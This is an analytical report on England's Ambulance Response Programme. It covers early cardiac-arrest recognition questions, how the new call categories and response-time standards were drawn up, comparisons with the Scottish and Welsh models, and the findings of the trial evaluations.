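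Services also used a second measure, the share of calls eventually coded Red 1 that the early questions had already flagged. It was 75% in the West Midlands and between 45% and 48% in South Central, South East Coast and the North East. The measure compares one telephone judgement with a later one, so it doesn't show whether the patient's heart had stopped. Part of the gap also comes from how services recorded calls transferred from NHS 111, which arrive with a disposition attached. The West Midlands still gave these calls a descriptor, while the other three services left it blank, which counted as a miss.

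### The price of catching more

South Central was unhappy with its figure, partly because it had done better before the trial with its own keyword method. Its staff found that most of the missed Red 1 calls fell under four descriptors: unconscious without noisy breathing, breathing problems, fitting, and stroke or other neurological problems. The service started sending a vehicle at once for all four. On its records from November 2015 to December 2016, that raised the share of Red 1 calls with an immediate dispatch from 46% to 77%. It also reported cutting the time taken to send a vehicle to a Red 1 call by 15%.

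South Central accepted that some Red 2 patients would get a vehicle earlier than the trial intended, but its account does not give the number. The counts from the four services allow an estimate. Each row of this table adds one descriptor to those that trigger sending a vehicle immediately.

| Descriptor added | Calls | Cardiac arrests | Calls per arrest | Arrests caught so far | Share of all calls sent a vehicle at once |
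|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top group, choking, drowning | 22,491 | 3,384 | 7 | 69% | 2.7% |
| Unconscious, other | 32,425 | 419 | 77 | 77% | 6.5% |
| Breathing problems | 91,136 | 240 | 380 | 82% | 17.3% |
| Fitting | 25,039 | 48 | 522 | 83% | 20.2% |
| Stroke or neurological | 30,040 | 48 | 626 | 84% | 23.8% |

Using all four together identifies another 755 cardiac arrests but sends 178,640 more vehicles before anyone knows what is wrong. Nearly a quarter of all callers would then get a response meant for one in 40. The first is by far the most efficient, identifying more than half of the extra arrests with less than a fifth of the extra calls.

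If those 755 patients survived at the national rate of 7.9%, and each minute saved raised survival by a relative 24%, reaching all of them a minute sooner would save about 14 lives. The true number must be lower, because in the South West a crew was already present for half of the arrests in the breathing problems group and a quarter of those in the "unconscious, other" group. But the estimate leaves out patients who never arrest, some of whom would also benefit from a quicker crew.

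The drawback is harder to measure. Most of the 178,640 would probably have had an ambulance eventually. But the dispatcher gives up the two or three minutes of assessment that would have shown which vehicle to send, or that the caller needed none. The programme had introduced the longer assessment to provide this information.

The choice of measure changes which descriptors look worth adding. In South Central, fitting ranked second of the four descriptors, with 1,242 calls that ended as Red 1, but it is one of the worst when measured by arrests. The descriptor for an unexpected death covered 588 calls and 201 arrests. Adding it to the top group would raise the capture rate by four points and would need almost no extra vehicles, so a service judged only on its capture rate would have a reason to add it. But doing so would save almost nobody, since no patient under that descriptor regained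 a pulse in the South West.

When the programme began testing new call categories in 2016, it revised the list of descriptors and, in the West Midlands, added "fitting now" and young children with worrying symptoms to the most urgent group, Category 1. "Fitting now" accounted for 4,469 of the 15,478 Category 1 incidents there, slightly more than the descriptor for arrest and near-arrest. In September and October 2016, five of the service's 570 cardiac arrests came under it. A long fit is itself dangerous, so counting arrests is not a complete test of the descriptor. But crews told the evaluators that most fits had stopped before they arrived, and that the simpler questions of the first phase had been better at finding real arrests. They worried most about acutely ill people in the next category down, who waited while vehicles went to these calls.

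### The 250 lives

Keogh told the health secretary in a letter that recognising cardiac arrests earlier could save up to 250 more lives a year in England. The figure comes from an audit by the London Ambulance Service, which compared its performance in the six months before it introduced the early questions with the four months after. The share of suspected arrests that handlers recognised early rose from 45% to 75%. The average time to recognise one after the call connected fell from 65 seconds to 35, and the time to assign a vehicle fell by a similar amount.

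Turner and colleagues used this audit to estimate that 272 lives a year could be saved. They halved the 24% gain in survival for each minute saved, to get 12% for half a minute, and applied it to the 2,269 people a year who were then surviving an arrest in England. They called the estimate cautious, but also wrote that further research would have to show whether recognising an arrest sooner got a crew there sooner. They rounded it to 250 in their conclusions, and NHS England used that number, writing that 250 lives "could be saved" in the body of the letter and "will be saved" in the annex.

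Several steps in this estimate overstate the gain. The 24% was a rise in the odds of survival, which is slightly larger than the rise in the number of survivors. It was measured only on arrests that no crew witnessed, but the 2,269 survivors include people whose hearts stopped in front of a paramedic, and a quicker answer on the telephone would not have brought them help sooner. Such people made up 8 of the 27 survivors in the English study whose circumstances are known. Handlers can speed up help only for the arrests they recognise, and in London about 65% of arrests were coded Red 1.

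| Assumption corrected | Extra survivors a year |
|---|---|
| None (the published estimate) | 272 |
| 24% applied to the odds of survival | 235 |
| Survivors whose arrest a crew witnessed left out | 165 |
| Only arrests that the handler codes as Red 1 | about 110 |

The last two corrections are rough. A proportion based on only 27 survivors is imprecise, and the arrests that handlers recognise may be more or less survivable than the others. The 24% is even more uncertain. Its confidence interval ran from 4% to 48%, which gives a range of about 40 to 450 lives on the second row of the table alone.

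A handler who recognises a cardiac arrest 30 seconds sooner can start telling the caller how to do compressions that much sooner, wherever the ambulance is. On the King County formula, this adds about one percentage point to survival for the most treatable patients, if nobody had already started compressions. *Ambulance telephone triage using ‘NHS Pathways’ to identify adult cardiac arrest* (2017) attributes a threefold increase in survival to correct recognition, through compressions and immediate dispatch together. That surely overstates the causal effect, because arrests are easiest to recognise when someone is beside the patient, able to describe him and to help. But compressions may well be a more dependable part of the benefit than immediate dispatch.

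Keogh wrote of "ambulances reaching cardiac arrests in London 30 seconds faster". The evaluation reports faster recognition and ambulance assignment in London but gives no arrival times for those patients. Keogh may have had London figures that the evaluation did not include.

The limited evidence from elsewhere is discouraging. Turner and colleagues found that trial services took 11.7 seconds longer than the rest of England to assign a vehicle to Red 1 calls (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 17.4), and that the median time to arrival did not change. They suggested that the early questions might account for the delay. In Yorkshire, the average time handlers took to reach a cardiac arrest code fell from 71 seconds to 62 during the winter of 2016–17, but response times to these calls did not change after the new categories came in. Demand and hospital queues were growing throughout this period,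 which could have hidden a small improvement.

Identifying an urgent call 30 seconds sooner may not get an ambulance to the patient 30 seconds sooner. If no ambulance is free, the patient reaches the front of the queue half a minute earlier but still has to wait for a crew. Under the old system, a dispatcher could send a vehicle as soon as the handler had an address, so on some calls the crew was already on the way when the handler realised what was wrong. On those calls, the early questions only restore a head start that dispatch on disposition would have removed, which is worth doing but does not produce 250 additional survivors.

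The national survival rate has since risen, reaching 9% or 10% at 30 days in recent months. With nearly 30,000 resuscitation attempts a year, an extra percentage point means about 300 more survivors, so the rise could include the promised lives saved. Better help from bystanders and hospitals could also explain it, and the older figure counted survival to discharge from hospital, a slightly different measure. These figures therefore can't show how much the three questions contributed.

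### What researchers have found since

*Accuracy of nature of call screening tool in identifying patients requiring treatment* (Green, Ewings and colleagues, 2019), led by a researcher at the South Western trust, is the best test of the early questions. It checked both stages against patients whom crews treated for cardiac arrest, a better standard than the telephone code. In calls from October 2016 to February 2017, Nature of Call identified 77.6% of these patients and the full NHS Pathways assessment identified 79.2%.

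Although those percentages are almost equal, the two methods did not find quite the same people. Green and colleagues report that 16% of treated arrests were missed by both methods. It follows that about 73% were caught by both, 5% by Nature of Call alone and 6% by NHS Pathways alone. This is a good argument for keeping both stages, since each finds some patients the other misses. The remaining 16% are harder to find because some of them had presumably not yet arrested when the call was made, and questions about breathing cannot detect a later arrest.

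However, false alarms had increased. Nature of Call had a specificity of 86.9%, so it flagged 13.1% of the calls that were not treated arrests. In the first-phase data from four services, the corresponding figure for the top group with choking and drowning was 2.3%. The comparison is approximate because arrests are defined differently in the two sets of calls, but an increase would be expected after services had added descriptors to catch more arrests. If six calls in a thousand are arrests, about one in thirty calls flagged by a test with these properties would be an arrest.

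The same team's *The NHS pathways (NHSP) medical call triage system* (2019) found that Nature of Call gave the lowest priority to only a quarter of low-acuity calls, and NHS Pathways to one in seventeen. Both systems were good at spotting the very sick largely because they ranked most people as fairly sick. This matters as much as the arrests do for a service that wants to close more calls by telephone advice. The longer assessment was supposed to show which callers needed no ambulance, but it seldom produces that result.

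*Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest by emergency medical* (Watkins, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined what callers in England said and how handlers interpreted it. Some callers described the signs of an arrest, but the service did not dispatch the call as one. The researchers did not think that adding more terms to the protocol would improve it. If they are right, further gains depend on how handlers interpret descriptions such as "he's making a funny noise". The wide differences between services that use identical questions also support this view. Training several thousand handlers would be slower and more expensive than adding terms to the protocol.

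Patients who are about to go into cardiac arrest are hard to identify because they are awake and breathing when somebody rings, so the early questions do not identify them. They also have the most to gain from a crew that arrives in time, as the figures on arrests in front of paramedics showed. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (2024) notes that most research on recognition has looked at patients who had already collapsed by the time of the call. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls that facilitate or inhibit Emergency Medical*, searched for studies of both groups and found 32 in all.

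In 2018 NHS England recommended that every 999 call begin with some version of the early questions, whether the three on breathing and consciousness, Nature of Call or a set of keywords. It also recommended that ambulance services report nationally how well these questions work.

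## How were the new categories and time targets drawn up?

The early questions pick out callers who need a vehicle immediately, but a control room also has to rank everybody else. The old system hardly did this, since Red 2 and Green each held about half of all calls. In 2015 NHS England promised to review Red 2 and to try out changes the following spring. The programme's expert advisory group soon concluded that reviewing one category on its own would not be useful. The reviewers therefore started with a "blank sheet of paper" and assigned every code that NHS Pathways or AMPDS could produce to a new category. Red 2 alone contained 1,842 codes, according to a paper that NHS England's board discussed in private in March 2017.

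### Ranking calls by the cost of delay

The reviewers wrote their definitions first. Turner and colleagues reproduce them in an appendix to their evaluation under the working names X, Y and Z.

| Group | Extra delay that matters | Death rate | Examples of what patients need |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, life-threatening | One minute is likely to affect the outcome | High | Immediate treatment where they are, as in cardiac arrest |
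| Y, emergency | Fifteen minutes is likely to affect it | Lower | Treatment for very low blood sugar, or a fast journey to a stroke unit |
| Z, urgent | An hour or more might affect it | Very low or zero | Treatment at home, advice by telephone, or a journey that can wait |

The new definitions ranked callers by how much harm a delay could do, whereas the old categories ranked them by how dangerous their condition might be. A stroke often does more lasting damage than choking, because a choking person can recover completely once the airway is clear. Choking still ranks higher because somebody has to clear the airway within minutes.

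The one-minute claim has good evidence, at least for cardiac arrest, but the fifteen-minute claim has much less. NHS England may have had doubts about the longer intervals. The March 2017 board paper kept the one-minute claim for the top category but dropped the statements about fifteen minutes and an hour from the categories below it.

### From definitions to codes

Two teams, one for each telephone system, sorted the codes in November and December 2015. Their members came from NHS England, four ambulance services and the organisation behind NHS Pathways. Janette Turner, who later led the independent evaluation of the new categories, was on both teams. Her evaluation was therefore less independent than the name suggests, though that does not make it wrong.

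The teams had little access to records of what happened to the patients under each code, so they used substitute measures that the London Ambulance Service had chosen for an earlier review. These included how many patients were in cardiac arrest, how many went to hospital, how many calls ended with telephone advice, and how often crews warned the hospital that they were coming or drove there with lights and sirens. A code pointed to group X if more than 5% of its patients were in cardiac arrest, more than 70% of the living patients went to hospital, and crews warned the hospital about more than half of those. An arrest rate between 0.1% and 5% pointed to group Y, and a lower rate pointed to group Z.

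Most of these figures measure how much danger patients are in or what crews usually do, not how much harm delay causes. A high rate of cardiac arrest shows that patients under a code are very ill, but not how much each minute of delay harms them. Only one of the tests for group X, that more than 5% of the patients a crew tries to resuscitate should regain a pulse, bears on whether a crew can help. The reviewers had to use their judgement to infer from the danger how much delay mattered.

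The reviewers also read coroners' reports on preventable deaths, and gave weight to a patient's age and pain. A broken leg seldom kills, for example, but good care includes quick pain relief. Some calls, such as building fires, get an ambulance whatever the medical need, because the public expects one. The reviewers took into account how common a condition was, too. Because England has a limited number of ambulances, moving a common condition to a higher group would delay every other patient, whereas moving a rare one would have little effect on anyone else.

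The programme asked all ten ambulance services for figures but gave them very little time, and they could supply only totals for broad groups of codes. Much of the detail came from London, which had results for individual AMPDS codes, and the South Western trust, which had them for NHS Pathways. Most codes covered a mixture of patients. If the figures were too limited for a confident decision, the reviewers put the code in the higher category until better figures arrived. This is the safe choice for any one code, but when reviewers make it for many codes, the upper categories fill up and urgent patients wait behind others who are there as a precaution.

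The last check compared the two telephone systems, which at first put very different shares of calls into group X. The teams reviewed their decisions, compared them with a list that Wales had drawn up, and met to settle the difficult conditions, including fits, sepsis, bleeding and sick children. They then expected group X to take 5.7% of calls in London, 6.2% in Yorkshire and 6.6% in services using NHS Pathways. The systems could still choose different patients despite these similar totals, which is presumably why the teams also went through the conditions one by one.

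Some problems could not be solved through the codes. A patient lying outside in freezing weather needs help sooner than one with the same symptoms in bed. Police officers ringing on behalf of someone else often cannot answer enough questions to produce a code. The reviewers listed these cases and left them for later guidance.

### Why the first version failed

Before the trial, the reviewers renamed the groups Red, Amber and Green. They also replaced the numbers within each group with letters, because staff might have thought that Y1 had higher priority than Y3 when the number only described the kind of help. The new categories went live in Yorkshire and the South West in April 2016 and in the West Midlands in June. Red calls kept the eight-minute target, and the limits were 19 minutes for Amber calls and 60 for Green.

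| Share of calls, April or June to October 2016 | Yorkshire | South Western | West Midlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8.4% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Amber, treat and transport | 43.0% | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| Amber, transport | 21.7% | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| Amber, assess and treat | 8.2% | 20.1% | 34.3% |
| All Amber | 72.9% | 76.1% | 86.1% |
| Green | 18.6% | 18.3% | 15.1% |

The West Midlands column adds up to 107%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. If the error is in the Amber figure, the true share was about 79%.

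Red was as small as the reviewers had hoped, but Amber did not help dispatchers decide who should go first. Of ten patients waiting, seven or eight would be Amber, and they might include a man with a probable heart attack, a woman who had taken an overdose and a teenager having a fit, all with the same 19-minute limit. The three kinds of Amber only helped the dispatcher choose a vehicle, and even that was hard to judge by telephone. The old system had put 50% to 55% of calls under a 19-minute limit, so the first version was worse by this measure.

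The reviewers could have foreseen this, because their own estimates before the trial put 55% of Yorkshire's calls and 73% of NHS Pathways calls in Amber. Their table has a question mark in place of the type of Amber for a third of all NHS Pathways calls. The definition of Amber explains much of the result. It covered codes with cardiac arrest rates from 0.1% to 5%, and about 0.6% of all 999 calls involve a cardiac arrest, so an average call fell inside it. The rule of choosing the higher category when in doubt must have moved more calls up. But the reviewers had planned to check the volumes each week during the trial and change the codes if necessary, and they did.

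### Four categories

The second version, which the three services adopted in October and November 2016, renamed Red as Category 1 but otherwise left it almost unchanged. It split Amber between Category 2 and Category 3 and put most of Green into Category 4. The reviewers also reduced the three kinds of Amber to two, marked T for patients likely to need transport and R for those likely to need only a responder.

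| Category | Typical problems | Limit in the trial | Yorkshire | South Western | West Midlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | Cardiac arrest, blocked airway, unconscious with noisy breathing | 75% within 8 minutes | 11.2% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| 2, emergency | Probable heart attack, stroke, sepsis, major burns, fits | 19 minutes | 53.5% | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| 3, urgent | Lesser burns, abdominal pain, non-emergency problems in late pregnancy | 40 minutes | 22.6% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
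| 4, non-urgent | Problems that need assessment, possibly by telephone | 90 minutes | 12.7% | 9.3% | 8.7% |

NHS Pathways sorts its results into families of codes, and the reviewers assigned whole families to categories at a time. One family went into Category 2 because the trial had shown that services could manage those patients acceptably within 19 minutes. The next went into Category 3 because its patients had "safely waited for up to 45 minutes". Most Green codes went into Category 4 because services were already taking more than an hour or two to reach those patients. The reviewers assigned AMPDS codes individually, using waiting times and the share of patients who went to hospital.

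The definitions depend on how much harm a delay does, but the reviewers relied on the absence of reported harm among patients who had already waited. This is weak reassurance, because ambulance services rarely learn what happened to a patient a month later. The reviewers also wrote that a workable system had to balance the size of each category and its time limit against what services could deliver. That is reasonable, since a ranking only helps patients if services can follow it, but it means that the boundary between Categories 2 and 3 is based partly on an estimate of capacity.

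Dividing Amber worked better in the West Midlands and the South West than in Yorkshire. Yorkshire still had more than half its calls in one category, and its Category 1 was well over one and a half times the size of the others'. Yorkshire used AMPDS, the West Midlands used NHS Pathways and the South West used both, so the triage system probably explains most of the difference. Turner and colleagues agreed but could not show exactly how it did so. If the triage system was responsible, two people with the same symptoms could get different priorities depending on where they lived, which the check between systems had been meant to prevent.

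The split between T and R did not work well either. In the West Midlands, crews took to hospital 70% of Category 2 patients marked T, for transport, and 64% of those marked R, who supposedly needed only a responder. In the South West the figures were 64% and 59%. Call handlers evidently could not tell the two groups apart, and the evaluators questioned whether the split was worth keeping. The national standards for Categories 2 and 3 did not include it.

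### The 2017 standards

Keogh's letter of July 2017, which NHS England published, set out the national version.

| Category | Expected share of calls | Mean response | 90th centile | Clock starts no later than | What stops the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 7 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 seconds after connection | First responder sent by the ambulance service |
| 2 | 48% | 18 minutes | 40 minutes | 240 seconds | The vehicle that takes the patient to hospital; if nobody needs transport, the first responder |
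| 3 | 34% | None | 120 minutes | 240 seconds | As for Category 2 |
| 4 | 10% | None | 180 minutes | 240 seconds | The vehicle that takes the patient, if transport is needed |

In every category the clock starts earlier if the handler identifies the problem or a dispatcher sends a vehicle before the limit. Category 1 has an additional transport standard, because the first responder may not be able to carry the patient.

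The time targets came from the response times the trial services achieved. The March board paper gives each service's 90th-centile response time, measured from when the call connected, and proposes standards "based on these data".

| Category | West Midlands | Yorkshire | South Western | Proposed in March | Recommended in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 min | 13 min | 13 min | 15 min | 15 min |
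| 2, transport | 21 min | 31 min | 57 min | 36 min | 40 min |
| 3, transport | 52 min | 99 min | 129 min | 90 min | 120 min |
| 4, transport | 113 min | 150 min | 215 min | 180 min | 180 min |

The three services' figures for Category 2 average 36 minutes, the standard that NHS England proposed. Jonathan Benger, the national clinical director who wrote the paper, acknowledged that he also wanted a balance between "media friendly" short times and longer ones that would be "difficult to sell to the public and to politicians". The standards had to be strict enough to make trusts change their fleets but achievable while demand rose, and he accepted that some patients might wait longer than before.

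These are sensible aims for a standard, but none is about when waiting begins to harm a patient. The trial defined Category 2 as calls where an extra fifteen minutes was likely to affect the outcome. Under the final standard, a tenth of Category 2 patients can wait at least 22 minutes longer than the average.

Keogh's letter gives no reason for the changes made after March. The Category 3 limit rose by half an hour. The Category 1 mean fell from seven and a half minutes to seven, but the required arrival time barely changed because the clock started later. The March paper started the Category 1 clock at connection, partly to make "gaming" less likely, while the July version allowed up to 30 seconds first. In practice the clock started after 27 seconds on average.

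### Why a mean and a 90th centile replaced the pass rate

Unlike the old pass rate, the mean has no cutoff at eight minutes. Each minute a crew saves lowers it by the same amount, whether the patient has waited seven minutes or seventy, so nobody gains much by altering a record from 8:01 to 7:59.

A low mean can hide long waits, and a control room can lower it by always serving the nearest patient first, at the expense of people in remote villages. The 90th centile discourages this because a trust misses the target if more than one patient in ten waits too long. NHS England also had a presentational reason for using both measures. Reaching nine patients in ten takes longer than reaching three in four, and Benger worried in his paper that a 15-minute standard for dying patients would seem "unpalatable" beside the familiar eight-minute one. He therefore suggested adding a mean for Categories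 1 and 2.

Turner's team had meanwhile brought together 40 people, including paramedics, managers, commissioners and patients, for two days in November 2016 to discuss how to judge an ambulance service. A smaller group of them recommended publishing the mean and 90th centile response times for all four categories, so that waits among patients formerly classed as Green would no longer be hidden. The group had evidence from other research that the public understood both measures. It did not discuss what the targets should be.

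Even together, the two measures allow some long waits. If a crew reaches nine of ten Category 2 patients in 12 minutes each and the tenth in 72 minutes, the service meets both standards, because the mean is 18 minutes and nine in ten patients waited only 12. Long waits are even less constrained in Categories 3 and 4, which have no standard for the mean. A trust that reaches nine in ten Category 3 patients within two hours has met its target whether the others wait three hours or twelve.

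### Why the ambulance that carries the patient stops the clock

If a paramedic in a car reaches a stroke patient after 10 minutes and an ambulance follows after 35, the recorded response time is now 35 minutes, rather than the 10 it would have been before 2017. Sending the car first no longer improves the figure, so trusts have a reason to send an ambulance straight away and, over time, to buy ambulances instead of cars. NHS England expected trusts to take one to two years to change their fleets. For Category 1 calls, the response time still ends when the first responder arrives, because anyone with a defibrillator can provide most of the care that matters in the first minutes.

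If the paramedic treats the patient and leaves him at home, the car's arrival counts and the response time is 10 minutes. The recorded response time therefore depends on the later decision about whether to take the patient to hospital. Benger's paper described this as an advantage, since it rewards treating people at home. It could also reward leaving someone at home who ought to go to hospital, particularly when the ambulance is a long way off and the case is borderline. Counting patients who ring 999 again within a day would be one way to detect this. The services already published that figure, but the group reviewing the indicators removed it from the regular set because it was hard to define and measure, and suggested moving it to the clinical indicators.

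The choice of vehicle matters more directly for heart attack and stroke, because the standards for these conditions cover the whole journey from call to treatment. In his letter, Keogh expected care for 90% of these patients to meet the standards by 2022, up from an estimated 75% for stroke.

### Scotland: sorting by cardiac arrest

In November 2016 Scotland adopted a new model based on how much danger patients were in. Its ambulance service used 24 months of records to work out how often patients in each group of codes were in cardiac arrest or needed help with their airway or breathing. Slides published by BMJ (2017) give results for two kinds of call. Among 57,853 patients with chest pain, 0.3% were in cardiac arrest and 4.4% were having a heart attack, which called for a fast journey to the right hospital rather than the top category. A set of seizure codes covered only 215 patients,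 but 30% of them were in arrest. Under England's broader "fitting" descriptor, 48 of 25,039 patients (0.2%) were in arrest. A fit can be the first visible sign that the heart has stopped, and Scotland's finer codes evidently picked out those cases.

The current definitions and times come from the Scottish Ambulance Service's *Unscheduled Care Operational Statistics* (2026). The times are for the week to 15 November, the most recent in the release.

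| Colour | Which codes it contains | Median response | 90th centile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Cardiac arrest in 10% of patients or more | 7 min | 16 min |
| Red | Cardiac arrest in 1% to 9.9%, or more than 2% need resuscitation help such as airway management | 10 min | 23 min |
| Amber | Cardiac arrest in under 0.5%, but patients are likely to need hospital or specialist care | 27 min | 1 h 43 min |
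| Yellow | Patients need care but are very unlikely to need life-saving treatment | 1 h 39 min | 9 h 47 min |

A fifth colour, green, covers the least urgent calls. Before the change, 30.6% of calls had an eight-minute target, and the Scottish Ambulance Service expected the new model to cut this to about 8%, according to *Scottish Ambulance Service begins trial of new response system*, from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE). AACE's *New Ambulance Response System aims to save more lives in Scotland* explains that the old codes had missed some life-threatening cases while setting an eight-minute target for patients who did not need a fast response. Only the top category, purple, kept a time target, and crews met it for 68% of those calls in the first quarter.

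The Scottish rule is easier to check than the English one, because anyone with the records can recalculate a cardiac arrest rate, but nobody can look up whether fifteen minutes would have mattered. The Scottish service does recalculate the rates, and in April 2026 it moved a large code called "ineffective breathing" from purple to red. The rule's weakness is that it ranks codes by danger, so a code full of people who are beyond help would go to the top. It also puts strokes and heart attacks in amber, where one patient in ten now waits more than an hour and forty minutes.

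The official arrest rate for purple calls is about 53%. The evaluators gave the same figure in 2019, so it is probably out of date. The rate should have risen once the category no longer included "ineffective breathing".

### Did the Scottish model save lives?

Stoddart, Cowie and colleagues (2019), commissioned by the Scottish Ambulance Service to evaluate the model, compared January 2016, before the change, with the same month in 2017 and 2018. Among purple patients, 30-day survival was 14.2% in 2016, 28.6% in 2017 and 26.6% in 2018. Survival in the other colours did not clearly change. The service announced that 1,182 more patients had survived in the first year, a rise of 43%. BBC News' *'Hundreds of lives saved' by ambulance response shake-up* attributes that figure to the service's own data and separates it from the university's study.

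Faster ambulances cannot explain the university's result. The University of Stirling's summary of the evaluation, *Scottish Ambulance Service New Clinical Response Model*, gives the average time to reach a purple patient as 8.58 minutes in January 2016 and 8.98 minutes in January 2018. If each minute saved raises the odds of survival by 24%, as in the English study of cardiac arrest, crews would have had to arrive about three and a half minutes sooner to raise survival from 14.2% to 26.6%.

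A change in who counted as purple is a better explanation. The number of purple incidents rose by 121% in those two years and the number of amber ones by 648%, so the new rules had moved a great many patients between colours. Nearly half of purple patients are not in cardiac arrest, and they presumably survive much more often than the rest. The evaluation's counts of survivors (32, 134 and 182) imply about 225 patients in January 2016 and 684 in January 2018. If the original kind of patient still survived 14.2% of the time, the newcomers would need a survival rate of only 33% to produce the whole improvement. (These numbers imply that the group tripled, which does not fit a rise of 121%, so the survival analysis may have covered only some of the patients.)

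Stoddart and colleagues rejected this explanation because they found no change in the false positive rate. But they also found that specificity, the share of non-critical patients correctly kept out of purple, was lower in 2017 than in 2016, and a fall in specificity is by definition a rise in the false positive rate. They may have meant the share of purple calls that proved not to be life-threatening, which is a different measure and could have stayed the same. Even then, "life-threatening" covers patients with very different chances of survival.

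Their figures for breathing difficulties, a subset of the red calls, show the same instability. The group had 2,018 patients in January 2016, 451 a year later and 2,044 the year after that. Survival was worse in the middle year and then recovered, which suggests that patients were moving in and out of the group. The evaluators warned that three Januaries of aggregated data could not support general conclusions and asked for longer studies of individual patients. Survival among everyone who had a cardiac arrest, whatever colour their call received, would be a better test, because recoding cannot change that group. The 1,182 cannot measure lives saved, because a category that more than doubles will contain more survivors even if nobody's chances have improved.

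### Wales: judging the top category by outcome

In October 2015, before England changed its categories, Wales restricted its eight-minute target to a smaller Red category. After a year and an independent evaluation, the Welsh Government made the change permanent. The target was to reach 65% of Red calls within eight minutes. The category then grew, much as England's had. By 2025 it included about 15% of incidents, according to the Welsh Ambulance Service's *Welsh Government Changes to the Ambulance Performance Framework* (2025), a briefing for its partners, and many of those patients did not need an eight-minute response.

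A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, asked for a review of the target in 2024. In *New ambulance performance framework and national handover taskforce*, the health secretary, Miles (2025), announced the result, a pilot starting in July 2025 that divided Red in two. Purple Arrest covers people whose heart or breathing appears to have stopped. Red Emergency covers those at high risk of this, for example from choking or major injury. Other conditions from the old Red category go to rapid clinical screening, in which a clinician listens to the call live or reviews it immediately and decides what the patient needs.

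Dispatchers treat purple and red calls as equally urgent and answer them in the order they come in, so a man in cardiac arrest does not overtake a choking woman who rang a minute earlier. This makes sense given the evidence on choking and on arrests in front of a crew, where help does most good before the heart stops. The purpose of the split was to judge the two groups by different results.

For purple calls, the main measure is the share of patients whose heartbeat returns and lasts until they reach hospital. The service also reports how soon handlers start giving instructions for chest compressions and how soon a defibrillator reaches the patient. Response times are now secondary and are the same for both categories, with a median of six to eight minutes and a limit of 20 minutes for 90% of patients. According to the Welsh Government's *Changes to ambulance response to focus on saving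 more lives*, the service concentrates on these patients because fewer than 5% of people in Wales survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital.

This is the only one of the three designs that judges its top category more by a clinical result than by speed. A restored heartbeat is a reasonable measure, since it happens while the crew is responsible for the patient, before hospital care can affect the outcome. But it often does not lead to survival, since about two thirds of the English patients who reached hospital with a pulse in February 2026 died within a month.

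The small number of cases is another difficulty. If Wales has as many resuscitation attempts for its population as England, it has about 130 a month. With a true rate of 28%, the English figure for that month, chance alone could move the monthly figure between about 20% and 36%, and the service would need a year or more of results to detect a modest improvement. Unless the rules count everybody in arrest, a service could also raise its percentage without saving more people, by no longer attempting resuscitation on those least likely to survive.

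Wales also had a large amber category that mixed suspected strokes and heart attacks with less pressing calls. In December 2025 the Welsh Government replaced amber and green with "orange now", "yellow soon" and "green planned", much the same division that England had made nine years earlier. Welsh Government's *New 999 call categories improve patient care and ambulance response* (2025) explains that the change should help the service to find and reach patients with time-sensitive conditions. The Welsh service's commissioners expected to adopt the purple category permanently from August 2026 if the evaluation of the pilot was favourable, according to NWJCC's *Changes to Ambulance Response Protocols For 999 Emergency Calls*.

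## What did the trials show, and what did they leave untested?

England tested its two main changes one after the other. Some ambulance services adopted dispatch on disposition, which allowed a longer telephone assessment, while others carried on as before. Three services then tried the new categories, without a comparable control group. NHS England commissioned Turner and colleagues at the University of Sheffield to evaluate both changes, and they could say much more about the first than the second.

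### The two designs

In Phase 1, the North East, South Central, West Midlands and Yorkshire services moved from a 60-second limit to 180 seconds in October 2015. The East of England, East Midlands, North West and South East Coast services kept the old limit and served as controls. All ten English services supplied weekly figures going back to October 2014, and the evaluators tested whether the pilot services' figures changed differently from the controls' up to April 2016, either abruptly or gradually. They adjusted for the season, the number of calls and incidents, and the hours crews lost queuing at hospitals. They repeated the analysis with London and the South West included, but London was making many other changes at the time and the South Western service kept altering its time limit, so the results below exclude both unless stated.

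A bad winter affects pilot and control services alike, so this design is much better than a plain before-and-after comparison. But services joined by agreement rather than at random, and with only four on each side, a local problem in one service can look like an effect of the programme. The published margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. Only two measures moved in the same direction in every pilot service, and both changes followed directly from the longer limit.

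Phase 2 had no controls because a Category 2 call has no counterpart in a service that still uses Red 2, and the rule for stopping the clock had also changed. The evaluators could only describe how the figures changed in Yorkshire, the South West and the West Midlands. They collected some measures that mean the same under any set of categories, such as the time from call to first vehicle for all patients, but compared them only with the same services' earlier figures. Collecting these measures from other services as well would have tested the categories more fairly.

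### What the longer assessment did

The table gives the Phase 1 changes relative to the controls. Green 2 is the only group of less urgent calls that all ten services used. The 95th centile is the time within which crews reached 95% of patients. "Own vehicles" excludes volunteers and other outside responders.

| Measure | Red 1 | Red 2 | Green 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached within 8 minutes of clock start | No change | Up 6.6 points (3.4 to 9.8) | No national target |
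| Median time from call to sending a vehicle | 12 s longer | 60 s longer | 288 s longer |
| Median time from call to first arrival | No change | No change | 149 s longer (8 to 291) |
| 95th centile from call to first arrival | 9 s shorter each week | 167 s shorter at once, then 8 s each week | No change |
| Own vehicles sent per call | Down 0.10 | Down 0.06 | Down 0.12 |
| Own vehicles arriving per call | Down 0.06 | No change | Down 0.02 |

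The reduction in long waits for Red 2 patients is the best result for patients here. The immediate drop and the weekly fall add up to about six minutes over half a year. In the analysis that includes London and the South West, there was no immediate drop, but the weekly fall was steeper and came to five and a half minutes. These times are measured from the moment the call connects, so changes to the clock rules cannot make them look shorter. However, demand and hospital queues were growing, and the evaluators explain that some of the benefits came from the pilots' performance declining more slowly than the controls', rather than improving.

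Green 2 patients typically waited two and a half minutes longer for the first vehicle. The evaluators describe this as within the extra time allowed for assessment, but that was only two minutes, so some of the delay probably came from dispatchers putting Red 2 patients first. The delay matters little to most Green 2 patients, but the *Ambulance Response Programme (ARP) Impact Assessment*, which the support organisation NHS South, Central and West wrote for the bodies that pay for ambulances, points out that the category includes drug overdoses and possible broken hips.

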